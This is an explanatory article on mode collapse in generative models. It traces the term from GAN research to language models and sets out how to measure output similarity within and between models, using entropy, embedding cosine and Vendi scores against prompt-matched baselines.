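# Mode collapse in generative models: why simple prompts produce near-identical outputs across different systems

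## What mode collapse is and what else can make two outputs alike

Mode collapse is a fault in generative models, the programs behind AI chatbots and image generators, that makes them keep returning a few of the many acceptable answers. The term often comes up when models from different companies produce similar things. For example, in *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models from more than twenty labs to name a tree in one word, up to eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the answers, although there are hundreds of familiar trees and nothing in the request favours one of them. When Parikh dropped the one-word limit, oak was still the first tree named in 95% of the replies, so the limit doesn't explain the result.

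Mode collapse describes the behavior of a single model, so it does not by itself explain all the similarity between different models' outputs. Two models can also produce similar outputs because the prompt allows little variation, because both reproduce the same training material, or because one was trained on the other's outputs. Telling these cases apart requires some background on how the models work.

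### How a model arrives at an answer

Given a prompt, a generative model assigns a probability to every possible output. A language model does this one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Because of the random draw, known as sampling, the same prompt can give a different answer each time. Without access to the model's probabilities, the usual way to estimate the distribution is to run the prompt many times and count how often each answer appears.

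A setting called temperature, written T, changes the odds of drawing each token. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Three candidate tokens with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% keep those probabilities at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the probabilities become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 2 they become about 47%, 33% and 19%. Parikh requested a temperature of 1, so a low temperature probably did not cause the run of oaks, although some providers do not reliably apply the requested temperature.

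A mode is a peak of such a distribution, a kind of output the model produces especially often. The tree question could have several modes, such as oak, maple, pine and birch. A model's default is the choice it makes when the prompt leaves the choice open.

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. First they train it to predict the next token across a very large collection of text, which produces a base model. The penalty at each step is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This penalty grows without limit as p approaches zero, so ignoring a whole kind of text in the collection incurs a large penalty, and training pushes the model to keep some probability on every kind. In the second stage, post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant. They train it on example answers, on people's preferences between answers, and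 by reinforcement learning, in which the model's own answers are scored and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

### Eight clusters and a generator that finds two

The term "mode collapse" is older than chatbots and comes from image generation. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). A GAN trains two neural networks against each other. The generator turns a random vector z into an output G(z), such as a picture of a dog. The discriminator receives pictures from both the training data and the generator, and estimates the probability D(x) that each picture x is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two sources apart, and adjusts the generator to produce pictures that the discriminator rates as more likely to be real.

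Goodfellow and colleagues warned of a failure they called "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator maps too many values of its input z to the same output. The later name, "mode collapse", refers to distributions with many modes. The generator should learn all of them but produces samples from only a few, as *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains. Total collapse onto one output is rare, but Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes partial collapse as common, with the generator producing images that share colours and textures or show the same dog from several sides.

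A toy problem helps explain why this would happen to a generator trained to imitate the data. Suppose the training data are points on a plane that fall into eight equal clusters arranged in a ring. Suppose also that the generator produces points in only two of the clusters, half in each, and imitates the data perfectly within those two. No single point would reveal the error, because only the proportions are wrong, and each of the eight clusters should contain an eighth of the points.

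An ideal discriminator would notice. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, give the formula for it:

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x))

Here p_data is the density of the real data at x and p_G is the density of the generator's output. Each of the two covered clusters holds 1/8 of the data and 1/2 of the output, so the ideal score there is 0.125 / 0.625, or 0.2. In the six clusters the generator misses, the score is 1 because every point there is real. Spreading its output evenly over all eight clusters would raise the generator's score from 0.2 to 0.5, so in theory the game penalizes covering only two.

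Actual training departs from this in a few ways. At each step the generator improves against the current discriminator, and it does best against a fixed discriminator by sending every z to the one point with the highest score. Suppose the current discriminator gives the first cluster 0.45 and the second 0.44. Moving any point from the second to the first raises its score slightly, and nothing rewards the generator for keeping the second cluster populated. Metz and colleagues describe each ordinary update of the generator as a partial collapse towards a single point.

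The discriminator also judges each example separately. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) point out in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* that, as a result, nothing pushes the outputs apart. Nothing pulls them toward the six empty clusters either, because the generator learns from the slope of the discriminator's score at the points it already produces, and a high score on the far side of the ring does not change that slope. To reach those clusters, the outputs would also have to cross empty space, where the score is low.

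Eventually the discriminator learns to give the crowded cluster a lower score. The generator then moves its points to another cluster, and the process repeats. Metz and colleagues saw this when they trained a plain GAN on the ring of eight clusters. The GAN produced one cluster at a time and kept moving around the ring without settling. The example of two clusters out of eight is therefore a simplification, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Metz and colleagues did see partial coverage on a larger problem, with 1,000 kinds of image made from combinations of three handwritten digits. A plain GAN produced about 31 of these kinds when its discriminator was a quarter of the generator's size, and about 628 when it was half the generator's size.

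Goodfellow's tutorial explains mode collapse by the order in which the generator and discriminator are optimized. If the discriminator is fully optimized against each version of the generator, the generator does best by matching the data. If the generator is optimized last, against a fixed discriminator, it does best by putting all its output on one point. Updating both at once doesn't enforce either order, and in practice it often behaves like the second case.

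The repairs fit this explanation. Metz and colleagues made each generator update account for how the discriminator would respond over its next several steps. With ten such steps, the generator covered the whole ring, and on the digits the counts rose from about 31 to 327 and from 628 to 817. Salimans and colleagues let the discriminator compare several outputs at once, so it could easily spot a batch of near-copies. Changing the cost function does not fix the problem, which suggests, according to the tutorial, that the fault lies in the training procedure rather than the target.

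### How the term reached language models

Part of this argument applies to chatbots too, although their usual training involves no such game between two networks. Reinforcement learning also scores one answer at a time, and if only the score counts, the best policy is to give all the probability to the top-scoring answer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, May 2022) made this point for language models and called the result "distribution collapse". The paper also analysed the common safeguard, a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting distribution.

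The GAN term "mode collapse" caught on for language models in November 2022, when the pseudonymous researcher Janus applied it to OpenAI's models in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, from the AI safety company Conjecture. Janus compared a base model, davinci, with a tuned one, text-davinci-002. Asked "Are bugs real?", the base model gave widely different replies, while the tuned model repeatedly gave nearly the same paragraph about there being no one answer, often with more than 99% probability on a token. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the base model spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while the tuned model strongly favoured 97. The tuned model's distribution stayed lopsided even when the prompt attributed the number to a fair die.

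Janus tried to restore variety by raising the sampling temperature. At 1.4 the text changed little. At 1.9 it soon became nonsense, and the parts that were still coherent followed the same template as before. A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the top token is 1,000 times as likely as a sensible alternative and 100 million times as likely as each of 50,000 nonsense tokens. At 1.9, the sensible alternative rises to about 1/38 of the top token's probability, but the nonsense tokens together become about three times as likely as the top token. Most draws are therefore nonsense, and the sensible alternative is still rare.

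Janus first attributed the collapse in text-davinci-002 to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer, but later added a correction that the model had apparently not been trained this way. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a reply, reported more collapse in this model, which had been fine-tuned on highly rated samples, than in the RLHF models. It defined mode collapse measurably, as a large increase in the model's confidence and a decrease in the entropy of its outputs. Entropy is low when a few answers hold most of the probability. This definition describes the outputs without implying a cause, whereas the term referred to a specific mechanism in GANs. Separate evidence is needed to show how much post-training sharpens a distribution that the base model already had.

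The meaning of "mode collapse" kept widening. Gwern Branwen's topic page *Generative AI mode collapse* uses the term for the general loss of variety after post-training, including the recognisable "look" of some image generators. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 70 language models, applies it both to one model repeating itself and to different models producing similar answers. It is clearer, though less convenient, to reserve the term for a single model whose outputs cover far fewer of the acceptable possibilities than its training data or its task allow, and to treat agreement between models as a separate observation.

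Model collapse, a different problem with a similar name, is the degradation that can occur when developers train successive models on the output of earlier ones. Rare content disappears first, and after enough rounds most of the variety is lost. This can lead to mode collapse, but mode collapse can also occur in a model whose training data contains no generated text.

Overfitting is nearly the opposite of mode collapse. An overfitted model follows its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones, but it may still reproduce the full variety of the training examples, whereas a severely collapsed model fails to reproduce large parts of its training data. GANs illustrate the difference. The tutorial describes them as resistant to overfitting because the generator never has direct access to a training example, yet the term "mode collapse" comes from work on GANs.

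### Four explanations for a resemblance

Sometimes two outputs are alike because of the prompt. Any two landing pages for a dentist will probably have a phone number, a list of treatments and a way to book, whoever makes them. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) gave six language models logic puzzles with two, four or six valid solutions. When they added facts that ruled out all solutions but one, the three models they studied most closely gave that solution in 95 to 100% of requests on average. That agreement is not mode collapse, because only one solution was valid. The prompt also makes open-ended writing more alike, though less strongly. According to Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, much of the measured likeness between models comes from answering the same prompt.

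Models may fill in what a prompt leaves open with the same default. Without the extra facts, any two of Hou and Tang's models favoured the same solution on 63 to 91% of one set of puzzles, against about 30% if one of the two had chosen at random. The models preferred one solution but could still reach the others, as the test with added facts showed. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar pattern in metaphors. Of the 750 metaphors about time they collected from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% compared time to a river.

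Word frequency alone does not explain these defaults. Parikh compared how often the answers given in each category appear in ordinary text, and the models' most common answer was also the most frequent word in only 14 of 96 categories. When the models had to name a vegetable, 92% of the 828 answers were "carrot" and only 4 answers were "potato", although "potato" is the more common word. The models also don't seem to translate one favourite idea from language to language. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports that when models had to pick any word in each of 44 languages, they usually chose "serendipity" in English, the word for sun in Russian and Spanish, and the word for cat in Japanese and Polish.

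A third possibility is that both models reproduce the same training item. Models can memorise a poem, a logo or a page template closely enough to reproduce it, and companies that collect data from the same web will often hold copies of the same items. Long, specific matches that the prompt doesn't account for suggest memorisation. Short matches are harder to interpret. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a description of a line of phone cases, both DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Both models may have memorised the same advertisement, but it seems at least as likely that they learned the style from thousands of similar ones. Tests for memorisation are meant to distinguish copying from this kind of learned style.

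Finally, one model may have learned from the other. Developers sometimes deliberately train a model on another model's outputs, which is called distillation. A model can also learn from another by accident, because so much text on the web now comes from chatbots. Branwen suggests that collapse spreads when people use ChatGPT's output to build competing models, which then pick up its narrow habits even without the tuning that produced them. This is plausible, but similar outputs alone can't confirm it, since both models might have learned from a third, or from the same human writing. Jiang and colleagues list pretraining data, post-training, memorisation and contamination among the possible causes of the similarity they measured, but do not decide between them.

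Shared common answers provide almost no evidence for this last explanation, because when two models both output "oak", almost all the others do too. Shared rare answers are stronger evidence, and Parikh found that models from the same family share specific rare answers more often than their general tendencies would predict. But the effect appeared only when Parikh pooled whole families, and no single pair of models stood out.

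Several of these explanations can apply to the same pair of outputs. If two models produce similar web pages for a dentist, the booking button may come from the prompt, the pale blue background from a shared default, and a word-for-word identical testimonial from a template that both models stored. It makes more sense to explain each shared feature separately than to explain the resemblance as a whole.

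### Two collapsed models need not agree

Two models can both collapse and still give different answers, because each may collapse to a different mode. The chance that they give the same answer is the sum, over all possible answers, of the first model's probability times the second's. If both give "cheddar" 95% of the time, they match in at least 90% of trials. If one instead gives "gouda" 95% of the time, they match in fewer than 10%, although each is as repetitive as before. In practice, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave "gouda" in all eight of Parikh's runs, while "cheddar" is the most common answer across the field.

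Models asked for a random number agree with each other on some ranges much more than on others. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which are trained to follow requests, and found that the tuned model's choices were less uniform in all 15 usable pairs. The tuned models mostly agreed on short ranges. Of 33 combinations of model and test condition, 30 favoured 3 when choosing from 1 to 5, and 28 favoured 7 when choosing from 1 to 10. From 1 to 100, the favourites varied more. The most common was 42, but 73 led in six conditions, 47 in two and 37 in one. The same kind of narrowing produced much less agreement on the long range, so a separate explanation is needed for why different models favour the same answer.

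Two models can also be alike without mode collapse. If two base models had each learned the same collection of text perfectly, they would have identical distributions, and each would still be as varied as the text.

The practical order is to measure how similar the outputs are, compare that with how similar outputs from the same prompt would be anyway, and then identify which shared features the prompt left open. Those are the features worth tracing to training. Tests for copying, from training data or from another model, come last and apply to details too specific to be a default.

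## Measuring how alike a set of outputs is

### Collecting the answers

How researchers collect answers can affect how alike they look. Each answer should come from a new conversation, because earlier answers in the same conversation become part of the prompt. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *NoveltyBench*, a benchmark of how varied a model's answers are. They put 100 open-ended prompts to Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro and collected eight answers to each. Answers from separate conversations were less varied than those of eight people. When the researchers kept asking for a different answer in the same conversation, all three models roughly matched the people's variety. A list of ten ideas from one chat is therefore poor evidence of what a model produces by default, though it is good evidence of what the model can produce.

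The sampling settings should also stay the same. Jiang and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and a "top-p" of 0.9, and later studies copied these values to stay comparable. With top-p at 0.9, the software draws only from the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability, which excludes rare continuations from the outputs being measured. Identical settings aren't always possible, because Anthropic advises against setting temperature and top-p together. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore set only the temperature for Claude models. The wording of the prompt matters too. When they changed "a metaphor about time" to "a metaphor involving time", the pooled answers of 13 models became modestly more varied.

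The number of times a prompt needs to be repeated depends on what is being tested. An answer that a model gives 5% of the time will be missing from 60% of samples of ten, 21% of samples of 30 and 8% of samples of 50. Ten repeats are enough to reveal a strong default, but not to conclude that a model never gives a particular answer. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 50 answers per model and prompt.

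Researchers need to remove broken replies before measuring similarity, because gibberish looks like variety. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) discarded replies that were off topic, cut short or full of stray system text. This removed less than 4% of the replies from most assistants, but up to 24% from base models. They then kept only the 279 of 300 prompts for which every model still had at least 30 valid replies.

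### Separate figures for one model and for several

Wenger and Kenett (2025) point out in *We're Different, We're the Same* that a study of a single model can't show whether its narrowness is peculiar to that model or common to language models. Pooling the answers of many models doesn't solve this, because the pool mixes variety within each model with variety between models. Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate this with two forests that contain the same 50 species. In one forest every plot holds all 50, while in the other each plot holds a single species that differs from plot to plot. Counting the species across the whole forest gives 50 in both cases.

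A model can repeat itself without giving the same answers as other models. Ten models that each have a different fixed answer produce the same pool of answers as ten models that each choose evenly among those ten. But in the first group, two answers from one model always match and answers from different models never do, while in the second group both kinds of pair match 10% of the time. Within-model repetition and cross-model similarity therefore need to be measured separately, and it helps to compare them. If answers from different models are as alike as answers from one model, the models are interchangeable on that prompt, at least by that measure.

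### Labelling the idea in each answer

The most direct method is to write down the main idea of each answer and count how often each idea occurs. The share of the most common idea, or top share, is the simplest summary. The effective number summarises the whole distribution. If the ideas have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where the sum inside the brackets, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy. With n equally common ideas the result is exactly n, a property that Leinster's *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) lists among the basic conditions for diversity measures. A third summary is the chance that two random answers match, which is the sum of the squared shares.

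Take four ideas with shares of 80, 10, 5 and 5%. Their entropy is about 0.708, so the effective number is exp(0.708), or about 2.0. The chance of a match is 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.0025 + 0.0025, or 65.5%. Here are the results next to those for two simpler distributions:

| Shares of the ideas | Top share | Effective number | Chance that two answers match | Average number of different ideas in ten answers |
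|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 10, 5, 5% | 80% | 2.0 | 65.5% | 2.5 |
| 50, 50% | 50% | 2.0 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25% | 25% | 4.0 | 25% | 3.8 |

The first two rows have the same effective number, although one has a dominant idea and the other has two equally common ones. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore report the effective number together with the top share.

The researchers had Claude Fable 5 read nearly all of their 750 metaphors about time and record what each one compared time to. To check the labels, they had a second instance label 100 of the replies without seeing the first set. After the researchers merged synonyms, the second instance's main label was among the first instance's labels in all 100 cases. This shows that the labels are consistent, but it is weaker evidence that they are right, since the same model produced both sets. However, anyone can check a label like "river"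 against the text.

The counting rule can greatly change the effective number. Some 132 replies offered several metaphors instead of one, and nearly all of these came from a few models. Counting only the replies with a single metaphor, rather than every metaphor, lowered the effective number from 6.2 to 1.9, while the river's share rose only from 80.5% to 85.1%. Schaeffer and colleagues saw something similar in 2,150 older replies from 43 models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. Removing one model that answered with long brainstorming lists lowered the effective number from 7.1 to 2.1. It is best to decide how to count such lists before looking at the results.

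Labels also depend on how finely the reader divides the ideas. Counting an ocean and a tide as versions of the river, or splitting the river into several kinds, would change the effective number. A top share of 80% is less sensitive to these choices, because no reasonable regrouping that Schaeffer and colleagues tried produced a second idea of comparable size.

### Counting distinct answers

*NoveltyBench* compares answers without naming the ideas in them. Zhang and colleagues treat two answers as different if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names therefore count as one. The researchers judged 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and used 1,000 of them to train a classifier, a small model that makes the same judgement automatically.

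The software takes the answers one at a time and compares each with a random member of every existing group. It puts the answer in the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does. The score, distinct_k, is the number of groups among k answers. A second score includes quality:

utility_k = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ · newᵢ · uᵢ

Here newᵢ is 1 if answer i starts a new group and 0 otherwise, and uᵢ is that answer's quality from 1 to 10. The benchmark sets p, the chance that the user asks for another answer, at 0.8. Later answers count for less because fewer users would see them.

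Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, collecting ten answers per prompt from each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.8 distinct answers and GPT-4o averaged 2.9. The small Llama 3.2 1B had the most, at 6.7, but much of that variety was of little use: its utility score was only 2.8, below GPT-4o's 3.3. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, eight of the researchers named eight different cars, while all five of GPT-4o's published answers were the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. This repetition isn't clearly a fault. As Zhang and colleagues note, one person would probably repeat the same recommendation too, and consistency can be useful in advice.

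A count of distinct answers ignores how common each one is. It also grows with the number of responses sampled, so counts from samples of different sizes are not comparable. Classifier errors add uncertainty. The paper reports accuracy on 100 test pairs as 79% in the main text and 71% in an appendix. If a classifier wrongly separated one in five equivalent pairs at random, ten equivalent answers would get an average count of about 2 instead of 1. Real errors probably fall mostly on difficult pairs, so they would inflate the count less for near-copies, but a gap of a few tenths between two models still means little.

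### Comparing embeddings

Labelling thousands of long answers is slow, so most large studies use embeddings. A separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers, placing similar texts close together. The likeness of two answers is then the cosine of the angle between their lists x and y:

cos(x, y) = x · y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Within-model repetition is the average cosine similarity over every pair of answers from the same model, which is 1,225 pairs for 50 answers. Cross-model similarity is the average over every pair containing one answer from each of two models, which is 2,500 pairs for 50 answers per model. Schaeffer and colleagues' figures for metaphors about time imply an average cosine of about 0.85 within a model and 0.69 between models. Answers from the same model were therefore noticeably more alike than answers from different models, even though most of the metaphors used a river.

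This measure takes little compute and needs no list of ideas, but its values have no fixed meaning. Across all 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, the same answers had an average within-model similarity of 0.805 with one embedding model and 0.831 with another. Researchers also dispute whether 0.8 is a sensible threshold for calling answers homogeneous.

Another problem with averaging is that a set containing duplicates can have the highest possible average difference, as Mironov and Prokhorenkova's *Measuring Diversity* (2024) points out. For example, four points spaced evenly on a line from 0 to 1 have an average distance of 0.56, but putting two at each end raises it to 0.67, although only two distinct positions remain. The average also changes little once variety is high. If different ideas have a similarity of 0, going from two equally common ideas to four raises the average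 difference from about 0.5 to 0.75, but going from 20 to 40 raises it only from 0.95 to 0.975.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that keeps the scale of the effective number. They start with a table K of the similarities between all n answers, with 1 for each answer compared with itself. They divide the table by n and compute its eigenvalues, numbers that describe how much of the set lies along each independent direction. These are never negative and sum to one, so they can take the place of the shares in the earlier formula:

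Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The score runs from 1, when all answers are identical, to n, when no two have anything in common. If two answers have a similarity of 1 when they share an idea and 0 when they don't, the eigenvalues are the shares of answers that express each idea. The 80, 10, 5 and 5% example then gives 2.0 again.

Embeddings rarely give different ideas a similarity of zero. Suppose four ideas are equally common, but the cosine between any two of them is 0.7 because they answer the same prompt. One eigenvalue is then 0.775 and the other three are 0.075 each, so the Vendi score is about 2.2 instead of 4. A low score can therefore come from the choice of similarity function as well as from the answers.

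Pasarkar and Dieng's *Cousins of the Vendi Score* (2023) extends the measure to a family of scores that differ in how sensitive they are to rare items. In the example with shares of 80, 10, 5 and 5%, the score of order 0.1 is about 3.7, close to the plain count of 4. The score of infinite order depends only on the largest share and is 1.25. Pasarkar and Dieng recommend low orders for measuring variety and the infinite order for detecting duplicates.

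Sample size matters here as well, because the score cannot exceed the number of answers. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) reports that the score settles with fewer than 10,000 samples when the similarity function uses a limited number of dimensions, as cosine on ordinary embeddings does. The score did not settle with the Gaussian kernel, another common choice. A study with only 50 answers per model should at least compare samples of equal size.

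### Images

The same formulas work for images once a model has turned them into embeddings. *OneIG-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, uses DreamSim, an embedding model tuned on people's judgements of which images look alike. It averages 1 − cosine similarity over all pairs of images for each prompt, then averages over the prompts. DINOv2, which was trained on unlabelled images, is another common choice. Copy-detection embeddings are better suited to finding altered copies of a particular image. Web page layouts need a score that compares the segments of a page.

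Human judgement is a more reliable standard for variety in images when people know which kind of variety to look for. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare the variety in pairs of image sets, with the right answers fixed in advance. When no attribute was named, people were correct only 30% of the time for sets of four images and 27% for sets of eight, which is about chance. Naming the attribute, such as the colour of an apple, raised accuracy to 82.5% and 53.3%. For the sets of eight, it rose further to 77.9% when people first counted how many versions of the attribute they could see.

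Albuquerque and colleagues then used this method to compare five image generators, collecting 24,591 judgements including the trials. They also tested Vendi scores based on several embedding models, including DINOv2. Leaving out ties, the scores matched people's choice of set about 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement rose to about 80% when people's counts for the two sets differed by more than four. Automatic scores are therefore useful for catching near-identical images but unreliable for smaller differences. They can also reflect the wrong attribute, for example when the background changes but the animal stays the same.

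When comparing a handful of images, it makes sense to choose one attribute at a time and record how many images in each set show each version of it. A count such as "five of eight show the same side view" is easier to check than a general impression that the images look alike.

### What a single score can hide

Two texts on the same topic can have close embeddings and still disagree. Qiu and colleagues give the example of two explanations of a "linear graph", a chain of connected points. One correctly says that the end points have a single connection, while the other requires every point to have two. Only the longer explanation has headings and a list of applications. Their embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.852, but three people rated the pair's similarity on a scale from 1 to 5 and gave it an average of 3 for meaning and 1 for form.

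Schaeffer and colleagues tested how well cosine similarity predicts whether two answers to a prompt share an idea. Across 15 prompts, pairs with the same idea scored higher than pairs with different ideas in a median of 73% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. Cosine similarity therefore helps detect shared ideas, but it isn't accurate enough to replace reading some of the answers.

Plots of embeddings can also mislead. An embedding has hundreds of dimensions or more, and the usual plot shows only the two directions in which the answers vary most. Jiang and colleagues used such a plot to illustrate their finding that metaphors about time form two clusters, a river and a weaver. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, the two plotted directions accounted for only 25 to 41% of the variance, depending on the topic and the embedding model, and reaching 90% took 60 to 110 directions. Clustering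 the full embeddings didn't settle the number of groups either, since one method found 6 to 17 per topic and another found 22 to 41. The labels were clearer. Only 13.6% of the replies used a weaver, which was less common than a sculptor or a pickpocket.

The study by Qiu and colleagues, from November 2026, goes furthest in separating the ways texts can be alike. It scores replies on 25 measures of meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. One of them, InfoMatch, matches each sentence in one reply to the closest sentence in the other by cosine similarity and averages these similarities. It then does the same in the other direction and combines the two averages, P and R, as 2PR / (P + R).

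Eight people rated 90 pairs of replies for similarity in meaning and form, to test which measures track human judgement. Their ratings of meaning had a correlation of 0.61 with sentence matching and 0.42 with whole-reply embeddings. For form, the embeddings had a correlation of only 0.14, which was not statistically significant, compared with 0.59 for checking whether both replies used lists. The raters agreed only modestly about meaning, so no measure could have matched their ratings of it closely. The sample is also small, though the gap on form is large.

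Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models. For each measure they computed the average distance D between two replies from one model, between replies from different models, and between random replies drawn from across all prompts. They combined the three as

N = (D_random − D_different) / (D_random − D_same)

N is 1 if replies from different models are as close to each other as replies from the same model are, and 0 if they are as far apart as random replies. For the yes-or-no features in this selection, the distance is the share of pairs in which only one reply has the feature.

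| Feature | Same model | Different models | Random replies | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole reply | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence matching (InfoMatch) | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Length in characters | 486 | 1,511 | 2,296 | 0.433 |
| Overlap of short word sequences (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Headings, yes or no | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
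| Stock opening, such as "Great question!" | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |
| Stock closing, such as an offer of more help | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models "say similar things in different words". The distances support this, but N exaggerates the contrast. Random replies answer different prompts, so they are very far apart in meaning, which raises N for embeddings. Stock openings depend little on the prompt, so random replies differ in their openings about as much as replies from different models do, which pushes N towards zero. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this and treat N as a rough ranking. The raw distances are safer to rely on. Two replies from different models disagree on whether to use headings 40% of the time, compared with 8% for two replies from the same model.

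A single score can also give the wrong trend. Qiu and colleagues compared 15 open-weight models, one from each of five families in 2024, 2025 and 2026. From 2024 to 2026, the embedding distance between models fell by 10%, which suggests that they were converging, but the sentence-matching distance rose by 9.6% and the difference in their stock closings more than doubled. Of the measures that changed significantly, 17 of 22 showed more repetition within single models, and 14 of 21 showed greater difference between models. The models were fairly small, and their size and design changed along with the year, so the trend may not hold for the largest systems.

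## Deciding how much likeness the same prompt would produce anyway

Two answers to the same prompt share a topic, a language and often a length, no matter who wrote them. Any measured likeness includes these shared features, so it must be compared with a baseline, the likeness expected without the effect being tested. The choice of baseline is the main point of dispute over the *Artificial Hivemind* study, which several later papers set out to check or extend.

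### The Artificial Hivemind study

In October 2025, Jiang and colleagues published a test of how much language models repeat themselves and one another. They used GPT-4o to pick out 26,070 queries that allow many good answers from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. They took 100 of these, and people checked that each was open-ended. More than 70 models answered the queries, and the main results cover 25 of them. Each of these 25 models answered every query 50 times, which produced 2,500 sets of 50 answers, or 125,000 answers in total.

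For each set, the researchers averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of answers. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of the sets. Answers from different models were less alike, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. The average similarity between DeepSeek-V3's answers and those of Alibaba's Qwen-Max was 0.82, and with GPT-4o's it was 0.81.

They also tested whether it is still possible to tell which model wrote an answer. For each query they pooled the 1,250 answers, took the 50 most similar to one another, and counted how many models had written them. If every model had its own distinct answers, all 50 would come from one model. The 50 answers came from about eight models on average, and from more than ten for some queries.

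The examples are more striking than the averages. DeepSeek-V3's and GPT-4o's descriptions of the phone cases shared an opening and the phrases "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models, both from Alibaba, gave exactly the same motto for a page about success and wealth: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Because the same company built both, the match is weak evidence about different companies' models. In the study's main example, the time metaphors, Jiang and colleagues saw clusters of rivers and weavers.

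Jiang and colleagues concluded that combining several models may not give real variety, because the models may share the same habits. But their only reference point for the similarity scores was random pairs of answers from the whole collection, which all scored between 0.1 and 0.2. They now note in the paper that this only gives a sense of the scale and is not a matched baseline for answers to the same prompt.

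### Same prompt, different ideas

In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues reexamined these results, partly using the original answers from 43 of the models. They first repeated the comparison with random pairs and got a median similarity of about 0.11. Only about one random pair in 2,000 scores above 0.8, which makes a score of 0.8 look extraordinary. But a random pair might consist of a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Two answers to the same prompt will be more alike than that simply because they stay on topic.

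Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a stricter baseline that uses pairs of responses to the same prompt with different ideas. For example, one metaphor might compare time to a river and the other to a thief. Since the two responses don't share an idea, any likeness between them must come from the topic, the format and the general style.

They found these pairs in two ways. For 50 of the prompts, software grouped the answers by their embeddings, and the researchers compared answers from different groups. This is slightly circular, because the same embeddings define the groups and measure the likeness. For 15 prompts they therefore had Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers each and label the main idea from the text alone. The two methods gave similar medians:

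| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | not given | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different groups of embeddings | 0.723 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, different labelled ideas | 0.703 | 54% | 20% |

A score of 0.7 is therefore ordinary for two answers that share only the prompt and a style. The lowest average that Jiang and colleagues reported for two different models, 0.71, is about what we would expect from answers with different ideas. Even a score of 0.8 isn't good evidence that two answers share an idea, because between a fifth and a third of the pairs with different ideas score higher.

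Some of the effect remains after accounting for the likeness that the same prompt would produce anyway. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8 even with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is 1.9 times the rate for pairs from different groups and 3.1 times the rate for pairs with different labelled ideas. The excess would be at least as large with ordinary sampling.

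This comparison is imperfect, however, because the 61.2% comes from answers by the same model, while the different-idea pairs come from a pool of 43 models. The excess is therefore better evidence that models repeat themselves than that different models give similar answers.

The stricter baseline may be too high, because it uses only text by models, and any style that all models share raises it. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for an effect of style in answers to different prompts, where two answers from one model scored 0.111 and two from different models scored 0.109. A model's own style thus adds almost nothing when the topics differ, but it may add something when the topic is the same. The baseline may also be too low as a standard for normal variety, because it excludes every pair that shares an idea. People who answer the same prompt share ideas too, so a group of people would also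 exceed it to some extent.

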